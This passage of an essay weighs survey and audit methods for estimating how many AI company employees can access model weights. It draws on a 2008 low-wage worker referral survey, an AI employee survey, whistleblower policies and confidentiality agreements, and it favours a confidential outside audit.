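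A list experiment is even less precise. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half see the same statements plus "I can read the model weights". The difference between the two average counts estimates the share of staff with access. If the counts have a standard deviation of one, the standard error with 300 respondents is about 350 people, which is more than the number of insiders. Even if all 3,000 employees took part, the standard error would be about 110 people.

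Both methods need a random sample from a staff list, and neither can produce the codes that n2 compares. In a referral survey, researchers could still use the die to ask respondents whether they had left out any colleagues. If 30% of 60 respondents had done so, the estimate of that share would have a typical error of about nine percentage points. Researchers would not learn from the answers whether the omitted colleagues had taken part, which determines whether the estimate of how many people have access is too high or too low.

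### A referral survey of workers who feared retaliation

Referral surveys can work among employees who have good reason to fear their employers. For *Broken Laws, Unprotected Workers*, Bernhardt, Milkman and colleagues (2009) used one to estimate how often employers broke laws on pay, breaks and other conditions. They surveyed 4,387 low-wage workers in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York between January and August 2008. About 39% of the participants were unauthorised immigrants.

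About one in five participants had complained to their employer or tried to form a union in the previous year, and 43% of those said their employer had illegally retaliated. Another 20% had a serious problem but had not complained, and half of these were afraid of losing their jobs. Participants nevertheless recruited an average of two others each.

The researchers interviewed people in places such as churches and community colleges, and a coupon served as identification at the door. Interviewers asked workers for details of their hours and pay, and the researchers used the answers to work out whether the employer had broken the law, rather than asking workers to judge that themselves. A survey of weight access could likewise ask staff whether, in the past 90 days, they had run a program that read the full weights, instead of asking them to interpret the word "access".

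Participants still mostly recruited people of their own ethnic group, and US-born and foreign-born workers formed fairly separate networks, so Bernhardt and colleagues had to use government data to adjust each group to its correct share. Scott-Curtis (2024), in *Design and Analysis of a Novel Respondent-Driven Sampling Methodology*, also criticises the choice of seeds, who were active and influential workers already known to the researchers. He proposes starting from a random sample and forbidding participants to recruit from their own workplace. A survey within a single company could forbid recruitment within a team, although n2 would then tend to be too high because it assumes random recruitment.

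The success of the 2008 survey is only limited evidence that a company survey would work. The 2008 survey excluded professional and technical workers, and it estimated how common violations were rather than how many workers there were. The most obvious difference is pay. Median pay in the 2008 survey was $8.02 an hour, so the $30 payment in Chicago and Los Angeles was worth nearly four hours' work. The equivalent for an engineer earning $400,000 a year would be about $700, and a payment that large for information about weight access could look like a bribe.

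The low-wage workers also described their own pay and hours, while AI staff would describe their employer's security. The workers had many employers across three large cities, whereas an AI company could reverse the codes by searching its own staff directory. It may also monitor work computers and messages, so staff would need to use their own devices to arrange interviews and give answers.

### Surveys of AI company staff

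No referral survey about access to model weights appears to have been published. The closest attempt is a survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees. It is open to anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The questions cover concerns about AI, ways of raising them and barriers to speaking up. Participants do not recruit colleagues with coupons or say who can read model weights.

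AIWI lets respondents skip any question, including which company they work for, and advises them to use a personal device and network. It has approval from Coventry University's ethics board and plans to publish a report.

The survey also shows how hard it is to combine anonymity with proof of employment. AIWI promises not to collect metadata (information about how and when someone responds), but says on the same page that it monitors metadata on survey completion to help detect respondents who don't work at the companies. It also asks questions that only an employee should be able to answer. A survey of weight access would need even more specific questions, because most employees don't have access to the weights.

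Interviews suggest that some staff distrust even official ways to raise concerns. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a public appeal, quotes one employee who did not know the company's procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected that using an official channel would bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal. These accounts show that an employer's promise of protection would not reassure everyone, but they were chosen for a campaign, so they can't be used to estimate how common such fears are.

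### Confidentiality and whistleblower rules

In May 2024, it became public that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign very broad agreements not to disclose information or criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe how the terms would have prevented even criticism based on publicly known facts. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them. Staff still had the ordinary duty to protect confidential information, which would normally include who can copy a company's model weights.

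Companies have since published more about how staff can report concerns. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI released its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, the first major AI company to do so. Anthropic still had no public policy in November 2025, according to *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. Anthropic did describe its reporting channels publicly, and it gave more details of its policy in its answers to the institute's company survey. xAI also said it had an unpublished policy, in its answers collected in the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

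Transformer then reported that Anthropic was about to publish its policy. Drew later wrote in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that an update to OpenAI's policy followed similar steps by Anthropic.

These rules protect people who report wrongdoing or danger, and someone answering a survey about weight access would usually be reporting neither. It is legal to have access and for a company to give it to 200 people. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" about AI risks, partly because ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity.

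California's SB 53 would rarely help either. It might protect an employee who told the state attorney general that a shared password put the weights at serious risk, but probably not one who told a university researcher that 12 colleagues could read them. Anonymity would make punishment less likely but would not make the disclosure lawful.

### The case for a ban and the case for an outside count

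A company could reasonably forbid its staff to take part in an unauthorised coupon survey. Staff cannot easily tell a genuine researcher from a spy, and the survey would create a partial list of people worth targeting. The company has a duty to prevent theft of the weights, so it has a reason to protect that information even from well-meaning outsiders.

A ban would also make the results worse. The people who ignored it would probably trust the researchers or already disagree with management. If they mostly knew each other, the estimate would be too low, and the researchers could not tell by how much.

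Outsiders still have a legitimate interest in the number of people with access. A theft of the weights could harm people who have no say in the company's security, and a company can make its total look smaller by choosing a narrow definition of access. OpenAI's exit agreements show that companies sometimes demand more secrecy than they need. An attacker would also learn little from the total alone, since it does not identify anyone.

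These arguments are stronger support for an outside count than for a survey with coupons. An auditor bound by confidentiality could inspect the permission system and publish only the total. The auditor could also check the company's roster by testing whether the accounts of some employees who are not on it can reach the weights. If the roster listed 224 of 3,000 employees and tests of 300 others found no access, the auditor could be about 95% confident that the roster omitted fewer than 28 people with access. These tests would leave out staff at cloud providers unless those companies also agreed to an audit.
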